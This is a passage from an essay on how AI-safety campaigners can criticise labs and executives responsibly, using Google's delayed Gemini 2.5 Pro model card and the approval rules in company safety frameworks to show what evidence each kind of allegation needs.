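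Weiss-Blatt's argument is mainly about apocalyptic language, which a group can use without naming anyone. Naming someone adds a separate risk, because it gives an angry person somebody to look for. One more open letter naming Altman probably adds little to his risk, since he is already famous, but naming a safety engineer with no bodyguards could add a lot. This is another reason to confine personal criticism to people with real power. Campaigners should also keep to workplaces and public events, and never publish where someone lives.

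After the attack, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". That is a fair request, but writing to a company to ask why its safety report is late is not violent rhetoric. Companies shouldn't be able to use the attack to avoid answering such letters.

### One allegation, written three ways

Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much the choice of target changes what a campaigner has to prove. Of the three claims below, only the one about the company is established. The other two are illustrations, and there is no public evidence for the one about Hassabis personally.

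| Target | Allegation | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company | Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and published no model card for 22 days | The two publication dates |
| The holder of an office | Google DeepMind's chief executive failed to make sure that a safety report was ready | Proof that this was the chief executive's job, and that he neglected it |
| A named person | Demis Hassabis knew there was no report and released the model anyway | Emails, minutes or a witness showing what he knew and decided |

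To call the delay a broken promise, a campaigner also needs the wording of the Seoul commitments and an answer to Google's argument about experimental releases. But they don't need to know anything about Google's internal decisions.

The published documents do not support the claim about the chief executive's office. Google DeepMind's framework leaves approval to internal governance bodies and does not assign the chief executive the task of publishing a report. A campaigner could argue that a chief executive is responsible for everything the company does. That may be enough for a public protest, but it would not show that he neglected a particular duty. The claim about him personally is even harder to support, because it depends on what he knew in March 2025.

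A campaign can call an executive responsible for a decision if the company's framework is detailed enough to assign it to them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes the chief executive or a delegate responsible for approving each deployment. Because a delegate can give that approval, a campaigner can't use the framework alone to claim that Altman approved a particular model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve each Risk Report, so a critic can hold them responsible for its contents. The critic would need more evidence to say that either of them knew about a mistake in it.

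When a framework doesn't name who makes release decisions, campaigners can criticise the chief executive for the omission, for example by saying "Google DeepMind's chief executive has not told the public who can stop a release." They can cite the framework itself as evidence, and a chief executive is well placed to fix the omission. This criticism is close to Thompson's idea of responsibility for an organisation's design, and it doesn't require anyone to guess who approved Gemini 2.5 Pro.

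Addressing the letter to the chief executive personally helps because, once they have received it, they can't say that nobody told them about the gap. If they leave it open for a year, the campaigner can fairly criticise them by name. Sending the same letter to any successor also helps. PauseAI wrote to Hassabis as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August 2025, but by September 2026 Isaac was describing him as its chair.
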